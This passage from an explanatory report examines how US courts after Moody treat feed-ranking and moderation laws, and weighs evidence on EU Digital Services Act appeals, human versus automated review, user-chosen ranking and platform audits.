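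In *Moody*, the Court did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without any content standards. A ranking based only on replies and follows would come close to that description. Structural ranking seems neutral because it ignores what people say, but this could also weaken its legal protection. A forum could argue that favouring returned replies is an editorial choice because it wants a certain kind of conversation, but *Moody* did not settle whether that would be enough.

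In the June 2026 order, Hinkle wrote that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation", in which both human judgement and algorithms shape a feed. But he added that governments might have more room to regulate a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them engaged. He refused to decide the Florida case without a trial, and *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the trial would take place in September.

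Courts have since split over laws about children's use of social media. A federal court in Virginia blocked daily time limits for minors, building on *Moody*, according to DLA Piper (2026). But in October an appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on accounts for children under 14. *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* (White, 2026) reports that the judges thought the law was probably neutral about content. The law applies only to platforms that combine algorithms with at least one feature it considers addictive. Neither case concerned moderation, but the Florida ruling suggests that a law aimed at how a feed works may survive more easily than one aimed at which opinions the feed favours.

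The United States also differs from Europe on explanations. Both state laws required platforms to explain their moderation decisions, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) notes that *Moody* didn't focus on this. In the Florida case, the appeals court found the duty to explain each action probably unconstitutional but accepted a duty to publish standards, in a ruling the Supreme Court later set aside. American states might therefore be unable to impose a safeguard that the EU requires.

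### Do the safeguards work?

Appeals have the most supporting evidence. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million (30%). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

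These figures don't mean that 30% or 52% of all decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. At the recent rate of 3.8 billion statements every 180 days, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, so the 165 million appeals would cover roughly 1% of them.

A Commission spokesperson called earlier appeal figures "the opposite of censorship", according to PPC Land, while Electron Libre interprets the Commission's data as evidence that automated moderation became stricter under the DSA. Reversals alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a platform that makes more mistakes also has more to correct. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta doesn't let users challenge decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*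 (2025).

Even a successful appeal may come too late, because if a forum restores a comment after three days, the people it answered may have left the discussion. Appeals also depend on notice. If a site moves someone's reply down without telling them, they can't appeal unless they find out. The best experimental evidence on notice, such as the r/science experiment, concerns rules shown to people before they post. It doesn't show whether explaining a demotion afterwards helps.

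Human reviewers can make mistakes too. Meta says its AI makes fewer mistakes than people, and the annotators in the Twitter study often disagreed about toxicity. On appeal, either a person or a language model can consider an explanation that the original system never had. A platform could compare the two by sending a random sample of appeals to both and asking independent reviewers to judge the results.

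Letting users choose how replies are ranked would allow one reader to put strangers' replies last without hiding them from everyone else. This is an attractive way to reduce the power of a single formula, but there is little evidence about its effects. The Bluesky experiment assigned people to feeds at random, so it tested the feeds themselves rather than the effect of letting people choose one. Many people may also keep the site's default.

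Audits can find problems, including the differences between dialects and languages described earlier, but they don't ensure that anyone fixes them. After the Commission standardised platforms' reports in July 2025, Trujillo and colleagues still found many of the faults that earlier researchers had identified.

An audit of structural forecasts would need an extra step, because a site that restricts every flagged thread can't learn which ones would have stayed civil. The site could leave a random 5% of flagged threads unrestricted, have moderators watch them, and publish how many turned hostile.
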